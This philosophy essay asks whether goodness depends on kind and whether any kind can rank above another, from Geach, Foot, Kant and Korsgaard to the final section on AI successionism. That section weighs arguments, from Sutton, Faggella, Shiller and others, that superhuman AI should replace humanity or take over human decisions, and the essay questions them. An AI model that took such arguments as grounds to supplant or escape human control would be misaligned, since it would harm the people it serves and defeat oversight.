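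Kant answers that the moral law holds for all rational beings. On Deligiorgi's reading, it takes the form of commands for us only because we also have desires that conflict with it. Kant accepts that natural goodness exists, and thinks of happiness in that way, but he considers it the wrong kind of goodness for morality. He also says that a good will is good "without limitation", which sounds like the plain goodness that Geach rejected. Deligiorgi replies that the idea has a definite content, because we recognise it whenever somebody does the right thing just because it is right. This reply describes what a good will is like, but it doesn't quite settle whether such a will is simply good or only good as a will.

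A Kantian would ask the wolf whether everyone could act on his reason for idling. They couldn't, because if every wolf left the hunting to the others, there would be no prey to share. This argument uses a fact about how wolves hunt, but its authority doesn't come from wolf nature. It would apply equally to a person who wanted a share of the harvest without helping to bring it in.

Thompson thinks Kant is wrong to replace the concept *human* with the concept of "a rational being in general". The life form that matters to our ethics is the one that arose contingently on this planet through evolution. In Foot's version of the view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what counts as reasoning well about action is relative to a species, and human reasoning that ignores human needs is bad reasoning. Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that if a slightly different species had evolved in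 our place, its standard of reasoning might have been different too. They don't think this makes our own standard optional, because if each of us is essentially human, none of us could have had a different one.

Woodcock tests the view with rational aliens. It would be odd if we couldn't use an ethical theory to judge whether Martians who think much as we do should be just or honest. Foot's defenders could say that the same norms bind every creature capable of practical reason. But then, he argues, they have adopted Kant's ethics and don't need to mention species. He thinks they should say instead that every rational species has its own norms, and that species with similar lives will probably have similar ones. Martians who have to rely on each other's word, for example, will need to keep promises. A species that lives very differently from us might share none of our norms.

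Levy says that if male lions became intelligent, they would probably recognise a reason to kill their rivals' cubs, and that on Foot's theory they would be virtuous in doing so. A Kantian can say that the lions would be wrong to do this, as we would be. Thompson's defender might reply that reason would change how lions live. Lions who could talk would have to justify the killings to the cubs' mothers, and might agree among themselves to stop. This reply is quite plausible, but it could undermine Thompson's position. If any species that acquired reason would come to value roughly what we value, however it had lived before, then reason seems to supply the standard, rather than the species' way of life.

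Kantians have the opposite problem, because they can't ignore life forms altogether. Suppose a rational species lays thousands of eggs in the sea and its young need no care. Its members presumably have no duty to bring up their children, although we do. A Kantian can say that a single law has different results in different circumstances. But the more of our duties we explain by how human beings happen to live, the fewer are left to explain by pure reason.

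Woodcock's last example is a murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), who believes that he has become more than a man and that his victims matter no more than slugs. A Kantian can judge him without deciding what species he is, because he can reason. Foot's defenders must say that he is mistaken about what he is. Woodcock argues that they aren't entitled to say this, since they deny that biology fixes our life form. This seems too strong, because they deny only that we can derive a life form from statistics, and it doesn't follow that a man can invent his own. Woodcock himself quotes two of them as saying that finding out how bobcats live takes fieldwork.

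The case would be different for a creature that really had another life form, such as a rational lion. On Kant's view, the lion and a human being are subject to the same law, so we could say that one has the better will. We would be comparing two individuals, and the cleverer one might well have the worse will. On Thompson's view, we could say that each is a good member of its kind, and we could have excellent human reasons for keeping the lion away from the cubs. But we couldn't accuse him of reasoning badly just because he doesn't reason as we do.

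## If goodness depends on kind, can one kind still be better than another?

Geach and Thomson hold that nothing is good except as a thing of some kind or in some other respect. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that no kind can be better than another, as Geach's own example of the flea shows. The inference seems plausible because a trout is good as a trout and a person is good as a human being, which seems to leave "better" without a meaning when we place trout below ourselves.

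### Big fleas and small elephants

"Big" needs a noun as much as "good" does, since a big flea isn't a big animal. Yet any elephant, however small, is bigger than any flea. We can say this because fleas and elephants both have a size. "A big flea" means roughly a flea that is bigger than most fleas, so the noun only sets how much size a thing needs to count as big. We can compare the two sizes without using the nouns.

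The argument therefore needs a further premise, that goodness has no scale of this sort. In Aristotle's example, "sharp" has no scale that covers both knives and musical notes, so no knife is sharper than a note. But one knife can be sharper than another, so the same word can allow some comparisons and not others. Comay del Junco points out that "bright" means the same thing when we say it of the sun and the moon, but not when we say it of the sun and a student. Perhaps we can likewise compare some kinds for goodness but not others.

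One of Geach's two observers might discover that a distant object is bigger than the one beside it without knowing what either object is, but he couldn't discover in this way that it was better. We use the noun after "big" to decide where to draw a line on a scale we already have, but we need the noun after "good" to know what to look for, such as a sharp edge in a knife or strong swimming in a trout.

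This makes "good" unlike "big", but not necessarily like "sharp". Geach thought "good" had one meaning throughout, and if so, we can at least compare how fully things meet the standards of their kinds. As Shields found, though, that comparison ranks a superb trout above an ordinary human being. It also doesn't show whether one kind is better than another, since every kind can have excellent and poor members.

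So goodness plausibly has no common scale, but the grammar of "good" doesn't prove this. Comay del Junco quotes Michael Stocker's remark that philosophers seem to believe first that comparisons require common features, and only then look for arguments for that belief. Someone who ranks one kind above another may not need a measurable quantity of goodness, but she has to say what her comparison is based on.

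### Chess players and animals

The simplest way to compare things of different kinds is to find a wider kind that includes both. A person and a machine can both be chess players, and "chess player" is a goodness-fixing kind, because anyone who understands chess knows that good players tend to win. If the machine beats every human champion, it is the better chess player. Thomson could accept this, since the machine is better in a specified respect. But a champion who loses to it is no worse as a human being, and the machine may be useless at everything else.

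To rank kinds, we would need a wider kind whose standard covers more than one activity. "Animal" is an obvious candidate, but it is hard to say what makes a good animal. Rollin (2018), in *Human superiority?*, argues that from a strictly biological point of view, one species can be superior to another only in surviving and in filling its niche, or place in its environment. Humans aren't obviously superior by this standard, since horseshoe crabs have existed for far longer.

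The economist Ng, commenting on the same article as Rollin, calls human beings obviously superior in general. He cites the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Another commentator, Susana Monsó, responds to such claims by arguing that superiority always depends on a standard, and that humans plausibly rank highest only by a human-centred one. All three know what animals are, but they can't determine from this which standard to use. People who know the rules of chess don't disagree in this way about whether players should try to win.

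Animals also differ from chess players in that each species feeds, perceives and reproduces in its own way, while the rules of chess are the same for everyone. If Foot is right that we should judge a mole rat's eyes by how mole rats live, we presumably have to look at a creature's species to judge how well it does as an animal. The standard for a good animal then comes from each species, so it can't be used to rank one species against another. The same applies even more strongly to "living thing", because it also covers oaks.

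We could also invent a wider kind to suit the result we want. Human beings do better than trout as things that can do arithmetic, and worse as things that can breathe under water. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, asks why we should judge an organism as a member of one kind and not another. He mentions a restriction from Foot, who held that we have no idea of a good tree-toucher or a good foot-waggler because touching trees and waggling one's feet have no characteristic point. This rules out kinds based on pointless activities, but not those based on arithmetic or breathing.

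Land considers whether a living thing's species takes priority over its other kinds because the thing belongs to those kinds only by belonging to its species. This is convincing for chess, because a woman has to be a human being before she can be a chess player. It is less convincing for "animal", since being a trout already includes being an animal. In any case, such priority favours the narrow kind, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use a wider kind to settle the ranking.

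### Scabbards, swords and Swine-Plus

Vossen (2011), in *On Thomson's Normativity*, proposes a different addition to Thomson's theory. Thomson considers how an individual measures up to its kind. Vossen argues that relations between kinds can also matter to ethics, and that they can give "good" a meaning even when it is used without a noun.

Vossen also wants to solve a problem about "ought". According to him, Thomson holds that when something belongs to two kinds with different requirements, the "ought" of the more general kind eliminates the other. This works well for a poisoner, who ought as a poisoner to use more arsenic but ought as a human being to use none. But even if dogs as such ought to chase rabbits, it would be strange if that cancelled a guide dog's job of staying with its owner when it sees one. Vossen thinks relations between the kinds can explain why one "ought" outweighs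 another without abolishing it.

This is a reasonable way to think about conflicting roles, but to rank species we need to know what relation between two kinds makes one better than the other. Scabbards exist for the sake of swords, so in a sense swords come first. But trout don't exist for the sake of humans, and without a divine standard like Aristotle's, it is hard to find anything else that both trout and humans exist for.

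A more promising relation is inclusion, where one kind has everything another has and something more. In *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Anderson (1993) defines one species as superior to another if its members have more goods proper to them. He takes his list of goods from Aristotle's account of human nature. All living things have the goods of life, nutrition and growth. Animals add perception, satisfied desire and bodily pleasure, and human beings add practical reason, knowledge, art and moral virtue, though other creatures may have some of these too. Anderson concludes that Socrates is "the Swine-Plus", meaning that he has the goods of a pig and others besides.

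On this account we don't have to decide whether thinking is better than eating. Someone offered either a loaf or the same loaf with some cheese may prefer the second without a view on whether cheese is better than bread. The account also doesn't favour human beings by definition, because a species with all our goods and one more would outrank us.

Anderson has difficulty deciding which abilities to count. A flying fish can do what a herring does and can also glide above the water, but he doesn't want to rank it above the herring. He answers that not every ability brings a good with it, and that we have to study the nature of the organism to find out which ones do. But a pig's sense of smell is surely important to the pig, and it is much keener than ours. Anderson can say that smell and sight both belong to the single good of perception, so Socrates has that good too. This keeps Socrates ranked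 above the pig, but only by disregarding most of what the pig can do with its sense of smell.

It also isn't clear why having more goods should make one being better than another. The cheese benefits someone who can eat it, but philosophy wouldn't benefit a pig, and a healthy pig lacks nothing that pigs need. The extra goods seem to count in Socrates's favour only if we imagine someone who could live either life and has to choose between them.

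### An informed judge

John Stuart Mill says in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Comay del Junco quotes this passage. If the pig and the fool disagree, Mill says, it is because they know only their own side, whereas Socrates knows both. Mill had already proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. If we apply this test to whole lives, we can compare kinds by asking which life an informed judge would choose, without finding a wider kind or counting goods.

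Most of us would choose as Mill did, but probably nobody knows enough about both lives to judge. Socrates knows the pleasure of eating when hungry, but he doesn't know what it is like to be a pig rooting in a wood. If a magician turned him into a pig for a week, the pig couldn't compare the two lives. After changing back, Socrates would have only a human mind's memory of that week, if he remembered it at all. A judge has to be able to reason, so every judge already has the good that the pig lacks.

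That doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. We rightly trust people who can read when they say that reading is worth learning. But they were once unable to read, so they know what they have gained. Nobody has lived first as a pig and then as a human, so Socrates can't make the same kind of comparison.

Even an ideal judge would be choosing between lives, not ranking beings. Anderson admits that it might be better to be a healthy pig than to be Socrates in terrible pain, with his mind failing and no hope of relief except death. Someone might also choose the life of a contented tortoise over that of a tormented genius without thinking that tortoises are nobler than humans. Mill could limit the question to typical lives, and we would probably still prefer the human one. But a judge who will live the life she chooses asks what would be good for her, so her answer is about benefit. We would need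 a further argument to show that the human kind is better.

### Taylor's eagle

Perhaps these methods seem to favour us because we choose the standard. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981), Taylor argues that people who claim humans are superior judge other species by human standards, citing reasoning, art and morality, which matter in a human life. Anderson reports that Taylor later asked whether reasoning is really any better than spotting a mouse from two hundred yards away. Good eyesight matters more to an eagle than reasoning does.

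Taylor's argument is part of a wider view of nature, in which human beings belong to the community of life on the same terms as other living things, all species depend on one another, and every organism pursues its own good in its own way. He doesn't claim to deduce anything from this view, but he thinks anyone who accepts it will find belief in human superiority unreasonable. Saylor Academy's *Anthropocentric vs. Non-Anthropocentric Environmental Ethics* adds that Taylor compares this belief to the class hierarchies people have invented throughout history. He concludes that all living things have the same inherent worth, so moral agents owe equal concern to the good of each.

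Schmidtz points out in *Are All Species Equal?* (1998) that the last step doesn't follow. If human beings aren't superior to eagles, they might be equal or inferior to them, or the two might not be comparable at all. Anyone who thinks goodness depends on kind should prefer the last option. But if two things can't be compared, they aren't equal either, so if Taylor's point about standards succeeds, it counts against his own belief in equality as well as against human superiority.

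Some of Taylor's critics defend the use of human standards. Spitler (1982), in *Justifying a Respect for Nature*, says that we can't abandon our human perspective but can respect nature without doing so. Anderson adds that which animals can reason is a factual question. A standard can be fair even though human beings devised it. We invented thermometers, but whales really are warmer than trout. Taylor's complaint, however, is that we have chosen one standard out of many and called it the standard of superiority, which is like concluding from thermometer readings that it is better to be warm.

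Schmidtz suggests a reason to treat some abilities as special. A cheetah and a chimpanzee can both run and differ only in how fast, whereas a chimpanzee can feel and a tree can't. He also thinks it would be arbitrary to count only the qualities that all living things share. The chimpanzee's ability to feel is a good reason to treat it differently from a tree, which doesn't care what happens to it, but it is less clear that this ability makes the chimpanzee a better thing.

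Taylor's critics also accuse him of not believing in equality himself. He allows people to harm wildlife for the sake of high culture if no alternative involves fewer wrongs. Anderson observes that this would let us destroy a colony of prairie dogs to build a library if there were no better site. French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, likewise finds that Taylor ranks species when their interests conflict.

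Schmidtz partly defends Taylor by noting that a soldier can kill an enemy to save his own life without thinking the enemy inferior, and that the same is true of someone who kills a bear in self-defence. But building a library is not self-defence, so Taylor does seem to give human interests extra weight when he allows it. Still, he could be wrong about libraries and right that no neutral standard puts us above eagles.

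### Important to whom?

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard objects to ranking creatures by importance at all, rather than claiming that they are all equal. In *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), she explains that goodness and importance are "tethered", meaning that everything good is good for someone and everything important is important to someone. There is therefore no point of view from which we could plausibly rank the creatures themselves. When people say that human beings matter more than deer, she asks to whom they matter more. We may matter more to ourselves, but a fawn presumably matters more to its mother than we do.

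Korsgaard doesn't conclude that value is just a matter of opinion. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she says that something is good absolutely if it is good from every point of view. As Sebo (2019) puts it in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, human beings could then be more important than other animals only if we were more important to everyone, including the other animals. Korsgaard thinks this could be plausible only if human good were the purpose of the whole world, and trout and deer were striving towards it too.

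Nearly everyone would save a child from a fire before a mouse. Korsgaard suggests that we can explain this without ranking the two. Memories, friendships and projects connect the parts of a creature's life and give it a more unified self. If a mouse's experiences are less connected, it may have less of a self to lose, so its death may matter less *to the mouse*. French also wants to rank creatures by their vulnerability and needs, not by their superiority. Schmidtz objects that a millionaire isn't more vulnerable than a pauper just because he has more to lose. Korsgaard's version handles this objection better, because she can say that losing a coat matters more to the pauper than losing a yacht does to the millionaire.

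However, her explanation is in some tension with her theory. To say that death matters less to the mouse than to the child, we have to compare what matters to two different creatures. That comparison doesn't rank the creatures themselves, so she doesn't contradict herself. But she concedes in a note that on her view we can't say which of two states of affairs is better when the goods in them belong to different creatures, and the choice between saving the child and saving the mouse seems to be such a case. She leaves it to a further argument to show how goods that belong to particular creatures could become good from every point of view. She also admits that she is ambivalent about whether what can matter to a creature depends on how unified its self is.

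Someone who ranks kinds can also reply that her claim that human beings are finer creatures than trout may be about excellence, not about whose welfare counts for more. We can say that one knife is better than another without saying for whom it is better, and Korsgaard accepts that a thing can be good in this functional sense. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson, whom Schmidtz quotes, asks whether it is worse to cause pain to a Nobel Prize winner. Most people would say that it isn't, even though she may be a better physicist than the rest of us.

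Conversely, people can believe in human superiority without favouring human interests. Anderson thinks that humans are superior to prairie dogs, but he gives equal weight to similar interests and expects the prairie dogs' interests to outweigh ours sometimes. Ng thinks that our superiority gives us more responsibility for animals, just as adults have more responsibility than two-year-olds. So even if Korsgaard is right about importance, we still need the arguments about standards to decide whether one kind can be more excellent than another.

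A believer in plain goodness will deny that all value is tethered to someone. Korsgaard says that this denial lets us imagine that we matter more than other animals without mattering more to anyone, and she calls it "the metaethics of human domination". This may describe some of her opponents, but a person could believe in plain goodness and still think that a trout's pain is as bad as a similar pain of ours.

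### Wasps and an empty world

If no kind is better than another, we can't place human beings above wasps, or wasps above mould. Many people will find this harder to believe than Geach's claims about adjectives. Schmidtz thinks it plain that mice are not the moral equals of chimpanzees, and that we should respect a cow more than a potato. Spitler objected that on Taylor's view killing insects and wildflowers would be as bad as killing people. In *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983), Taylor replied to this and other objections and maintained that his outlook was reasonable.

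Those who think kinds can't be compared can keep most of our practical judgements. We have a reason to be kinder to cows than to potatoes, because cows can suffer and potatoes can't. Someone can also rescue a child from a burning barn and leave a wasps' nest behind without deciding which is the better kind of thing, because the child has a future she cares about and parents who love her, and we may owe her our help.

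But suppose there are two distant planets that we can never help or harm, one inhabited only by wasps and the other by people much like us. Many of us would still say the second has the better inhabitants. Since we can't affect either planet, we can't be talking about how to treat them. A defender of incomparability has to say that we are only expressing our preference for human company, or that we think we mean something when we don't.

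Korsgaard also has trouble saying that a world of forests, whales and people is better than a lifeless world of bare rock. According to The New York Review of Books, she concludes that the lives and happiness of all conscious creatures are absolutely good, because they are good from everyone's point of view. So she can say that the first world contains a great deal of good. But if she says that it is better than the second, we can ask whom it is better for. The whales and people wouldn't be worse off in the world of rock, because they wouldn't exist there. A follower of Thomson has a similar problem, since "world" doesn't seem to be a kind that sets a standard for its members.

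Some people will accept this because an empty world contains nobody to regret it. They may be less willing to accept another implication of Korsgaard's note, that if one person will get a scratch unless another dies, we can't call the scratch the better outcome. Her view allows us to make a change in the name of the good only if it benefits someone and makes nobody worse off. She acknowledges that some people find these consequences hard to accept, and anyone who is surer about the scratch than about the theory has a good reason to reject the theory. Rejecting it would let us compare outcomes again, but it wouldn't show that one kind is better than another, since the living world could be better than bare rock even if whales were no better than wasps.

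## Would this stop anyone ranking superhuman minds above human beings?

Human beings rank highest, or at worst equal, in most of these comparisons. But we would rank below minds that exceeded ours as far as ours exceed a trout's, and some people think that if somebody builds such minds, we should make way for them. Journalists have begun to call these people AI successionists. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition, which says that successionists regard AI as our rightful heir and think it wrong to keep down machines that could become our "moral superiors".

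Geach would ask what superhuman minds are supposed to be better *as*. Only some successionists can answer him, because they don't all mean the same thing by "better".

### Children and bootloaders

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and an early enthusiast for superhuman minds, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would become as complex as we are within a century, and eventually "something transcending everything we know". In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or shaken off some of its inherited limitations. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. By "transcending" he seems to mean more able. The comparison with children doesn't rank anyone,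 since parents can gladly leave the world to their children without thinking them better.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation can speak for humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that in the long run the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that those beings would be better than us, just as a burglar isn't better than the householder because he was clever enough to take the silver.

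But Sutton also wants us to be proud of the change. Taking what he calls "the point of view of the universe", he describes a history that runs from dust to stars, then to life, and now to designed beings. In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella built a programme around Moravec's phrase "worthy successor", by which he means an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to rule the future instead of humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating one. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro says Faggella thinks we have a duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro also says that Faggella speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes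 to be something like the spark of life.

Elon Musk sounded worried in 2014, when he tweeted that he hoped we weren't just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and a reply from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That may be unfair, since Musk has also called himself "very pro-human" in an interview and said he wants humans to be along for the ride. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine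 Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) notes that he still warns about the risks of AI.

Thomson could agree with Musk that a good bootloader gets the system running, since "bootloader" is a goodness-fixing kind. But it doesn't follow that a good human being gets a system running. We can judge people as bootloaders, just as we can judge a trout as an umbrella, but a person who does badly by that standard may have nothing wrong with her.

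### Good from nobody's point of view

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that at Musk's 2015 birthday party, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. It would hardly be desirable for the people it replaced, and the digital beings who might enjoy it don't exist yet. Page's words, like Sutton's, suggest that it would simply be desirable, rather than desirable for anyone in particular. On this view, intelligence, complexity or potentia is good wherever it occurs, and the universe is better for having more of it.

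If nothing is plainly good, this argument fails, because "step" is as empty a noun as "event" and nobody has said in what respect the step would be good. But the arguments against plain goodness were not conclusive, so a successionist who is prepared to defend plain goodness can still make this argument.

He would still have a good deal to prove. Intelligence isn't obviously good wherever it occurs, since a clever poisoner isn't obviously better than a stupid one. Complexity is a worse candidate. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* remarks that if your mathematics implies that a giant random matrix has the most value, you should distrust your mathematics. Even if knowledge is plainly good, the person who knows most needn't be the best person. Sutton adds that we will understand designed beings and be able to change them quickly, which we can't do with our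 children. That makes them better suited to redesign, but it is hard to see why it would make them better for the universe.

Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, raises a related problem for people who want human beings to turn themselves into something greater. He argues that their case needs values with some claim to be universal, and that the attempt to supply them fails, which leaves posthumanity "an unintelligible concept with no moral force". This may be true of the view from the universe, but it is too strong if applied to everyone who wants successors, because some of them make claims that are easy to understand.

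### Better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and make better use of resources, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet to them. He wants this to happen without killing or coercion. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, until the remaining humans lived out their days with their artificial offspring. He says this would be the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't say we would be wrong to refuse.

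Shiller assumes that we will be able to make minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes that we could leave out our worst features. We grow old, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly because evolution fitted us to survive, not to be happy.

Shiller's moral premise is that we should make the lives of later generations much better whenever we can do so at a fairly small sacrifice, even when our choice affects who will exist. He defends it by comparison with climate change. A policy that warms the planet also changes who has children with whom, so the people who suffer from the heat wouldn't have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, yet most of us think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves this way. We must therefore be objecting to the choice of a future with less well-being,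 not to harming particular people. But then, Shiller argues, it is hard to see why we don't have a similar reason to choose a future with more.

Shiller's argument requires the artificial creatures' lives to be better for them, not that they be better *things* than we are. Geach's and Thomson's followers accept that things can be good for someone, so the view that goodness depends on kind doesn't block the argument by itself. But it makes one step harder to defend. Shiller says that our lives are far from optimal and that artificial lives could come much closer. If he means closer to the best life possible for that kind of creature, a healthy trout may already be ahead of us, yet nobody thinks trout should replace us. He must mean that the artificial creatures would have more well-being than we do, on a scale that covers both. Such a comparison is plausible for pain, but less so for friendship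 or achievement if what is good for a creature depends on how its kind lives.

Thomson and Korsgaard could also ask for whom the future would be better. If we never make the artificial creatures, we deprive nobody, so "a better future" looks like a claim that one outcome is simply better than another. This objection is serious, but anyone who accepts it has to find another explanation of why we shouldn't ruin the climate for future people who wouldn't exist if we hadn't ruined it.

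In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss how much more welfare digital minds, which run on computers, might have than human beings. Such a mind might copy itself in minutes, need few resources, think far faster than we do and perhaps enjoy more intense pleasures. They call it a "super-beneficiary" because it would get much more welfare than a human being out of the same resources. That wouldn't make it a better being. If a drug cures Ann's migraine and does little for Bob's, we have a reason to give it to Ann, but no reason to rank her above him.

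Shulman and Bostrom also point out that we might not have to choose between digital minds and human beings. If digital minds had 99.99 per cent of the resources of a very rich civilisation, human beings might still live splendidly on the rest. Shiller allows only that we might keep a token number of humans, in small communities, for the sake of diversity.

### Owing more to a machine than to a child

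Besides super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom consider minds whose interests would count for more than ours even when the benefit was the same size. That is a claim about moral status, or what we owe a being for its own sake. Most of us think we owe more to a child than to a mouse, so perhaps we would owe more to a superhuman mind than to a child. The phrase "moral superiors" may suggest this, but it can also mean beings who behave better than we do. A saint is our moral superior in that sense, but murdering a saint is no worse than murdering anyone else.

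Allen Buchanan, in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), doubted that any being could have a higher status than a person's. He treated personhood as a threshold. Someone who can respond to reasons and answer for what she does is a person, and doing these things better doesn't make her more of a person. A critic might reply that we would probably place the highest threshold just below ourselves even if there were a higher one. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives us no reason to believe in a higher threshold, and it is hard to say what crossing one would involve.

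Geach's point about nouns doesn't settle this dispute, because a being's status is a matter of what others owe it, not how good it is. Korsgaard's question is more relevant, since she would ask to whom the superhuman mind matters more.

People sometimes argue for a higher status for AI than for humans when their reasons support only equal status. Faggella gave his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees the title *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. But mice are conscious, and we don't step aside for them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If they are persons, he is right, but we can refuse to enslave them without giving up our own place to them.

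Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, an essay on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, warns that if human worth depends on intelligence, AI could have a greater claim to dignity than we do. The Pope bases that worth on our creation in the image of God. Someone who doesn't believe in God can reach much the same result with Buchanan's threshold, though she will have trouble explaining the worth of newborn babies, who can't yet answer for anything.

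### Better judges

Forethought, a research organisation, argued in June 2026 that we should hand over some of our most consequential decisions to AIs, mainly because they would decide much better than we do. This is the easiest of the claims to reconcile with Geach and Thomson. There are standards for being a good judge or a good adviser, and a machine may meet them better than any human being. Perhaps there are standards for being a good mind too, if minds are for thinking. But having a better mind doesn't make something a better being, just as having better eyes doesn't make the hawk a better animal than the mole rat.

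Still, being a better judge may be a good reason for having authority, as when we let surgeons decide where to cut. Forethought goes further and argues that if AIs locked in something close to our present values, the world would probably miss out on almost all possible value. "Value" here can't just mean what a good judge would deliver, because we need to know what the judge is trying to achieve. If it means welfare, we return to Shiller's argument, and if it means value from nobody's point of view, to Sutton's.

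Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the hopeful versions of such a future leave little room for human self-determination. Aristotle's function argument supports her up to a point, because it makes the human good an activity. If living well includes deciding well, a machine that decides everything for us takes away part of the good life it was supposed to secure, however wise its decisions. Sutton would answer that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs. That is true, but a village could presumably leave nuclear strategy to a machine and still run its own school, so Teslo's objection is much stronger against a machine that runs the school too.

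### What kind of thing is an artificial mind?

If an artificial mind is an artefact, like a knife, its standard comes from its makers' purpose. Vox reports that the former congressman Brad Carson said at the "Worthy Successor" symposium that one option was for AI to be "just a tool for us". A tool that got rid of its users would be a very bad one. But this standard protects us only as long as the makers want a tool. If Faggella's admirers built a machine to replace us, it would be good of its kind if it succeeded, which would be no more comforting than knowing that a doomsday device is well made.

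Suppose instead that things can go well or badly for the machine, whatever its makers wanted. Then it has a good of its own, and we can't judge it only by what its makers built it to do. Similarly, parents may have a son to take over the farm, but he isn't a defective child if he becomes a dentist. The machine might also have a second standard from its users, as Foot's horse has one from its rider.

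The machine's own standard is harder to identify. Foot and Thompson start from how a species lives, and deer have lived in much the same way for a very long time. Sutton expects that AIs will design other AIs and may not reproduce at all. If each machine differs greatly from the one that designed it, they may have no settled way of life by which to judge any of them a good specimen. We may not even know how many machines there are to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the question of whether many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

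Foot's defenders could reply that a life form doesn't need many members or a long history, and even a single machine must do something to keep itself going. But a thing can keep itself going in ways that don't show whether it ought to be honest. A Kantian has less difficulty, because she can judge the machine as a rational being, as she judged the intelligent lion. She could then say that a particular machine had a better will than a particular man on one occasion, though the man might have the better will on another. She couldn't conclude from this that machines are a better kind of being.

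Torres observes that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. If someone can survive this change, she may benefit from it, and we needn't decide whether she is still a human being. If she can't survive it, a different being gets the benefit, and she needs Shiller's argument.

### Which side are you on?

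Even if superhuman minds were better than us in one of these senses, that wouldn't directly settle whether we should give way to them. Bernard Williams illustrates this in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He denied that human beings are important from a cosmic point of view, because he didn't think there was one. It doesn't follow that we are unimportant, since we are important from our own point of view. He then imagined visitors from another planet who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They know our history well and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until somebody removes us. Some human beings find their reasoning sound and offer to help, and Williams thought the question to put to these people was "Which side are you on?"

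Even if the visitors do rank higher than we do, that doesn't settle whether we have any reason to give way. If a family of saints moves in next door, you don't owe them your house. And a man may give up his place in a lifeboat without thinking that the person who takes it is better than he is. So someone who accepts that superhuman minds are simply better can still refuse to make way for them, and someone who thinks the comparison is senseless might step aside anyway.

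Panickssery takes a similar view in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that it would be hard to defend a definition of value that required biological human beings. She objects to being replaced because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities.

Critics reply that this licenses prejudice. Shiller says that attachment to our own existence leads to familiar biases in favour of our own sex, race or species, and Persuasion repeats the story that Page called Musk a "speciesist". A white supremacist can also ask whose side you are on. Williams answered that racists hardly ever treat "he's white" as a reason by itself. They add something false about who is clever or responsible, whereas nearly everyone accepts "it's a human being" as a reason on its own. This may describe racists correctly, but a racist who dropped the false claims and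 simply preferred his own race would be no better.

Williams also thought that, with other animals, the only question is how we should treat them, since they can't take part in the argument. That won't help with superhuman minds, which could argue very well. They could ask us to justify ourselves and challenge our answers, much as subjects who have learned to read could challenge a ruling class.

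The comparison with families gives loyalty a more modest role. I may save my own daughter from a fire before yours, but I may not burn down your house to improve her view. Similarly, we may be entitled to keep a place for ourselves, but not to enslave artificial minds or ignore their suffering. An appeal to loyalty also won't persuade people who don't feel it. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* maintains that we may keep our goals without proving they are the best, and a commenter objects that people who want to build our successors could say the same.

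So even if Geach and Thomson are entirely right, it doesn't follow that replacing humanity would be wrong. If no kind is better than another, we can't object to the machines on the ground that human beings are better. The most obvious objections concern people already alive, who have rights and plans and mostly want descendants. Torres says that practically all 8.3 billion of us don't want digital beings to take over, but cites no survey. If even half of us feel that way, nobody could replace us without a great deal of force, which Shiller rules out. Sutton also says he wants any change to be voluntary.

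In the hardest case, everyone freely chooses, over several centuries, to have artificial children instead of human ones, and the last human beings die content. Foot didn't think it a defect to choose not to have children, so she couldn't easily say that any of these people had acted badly. We might still think that something had been lost, as we do when the last speaker of a language dies, even though we don't think her language was better than the ones her grandchildren speak.
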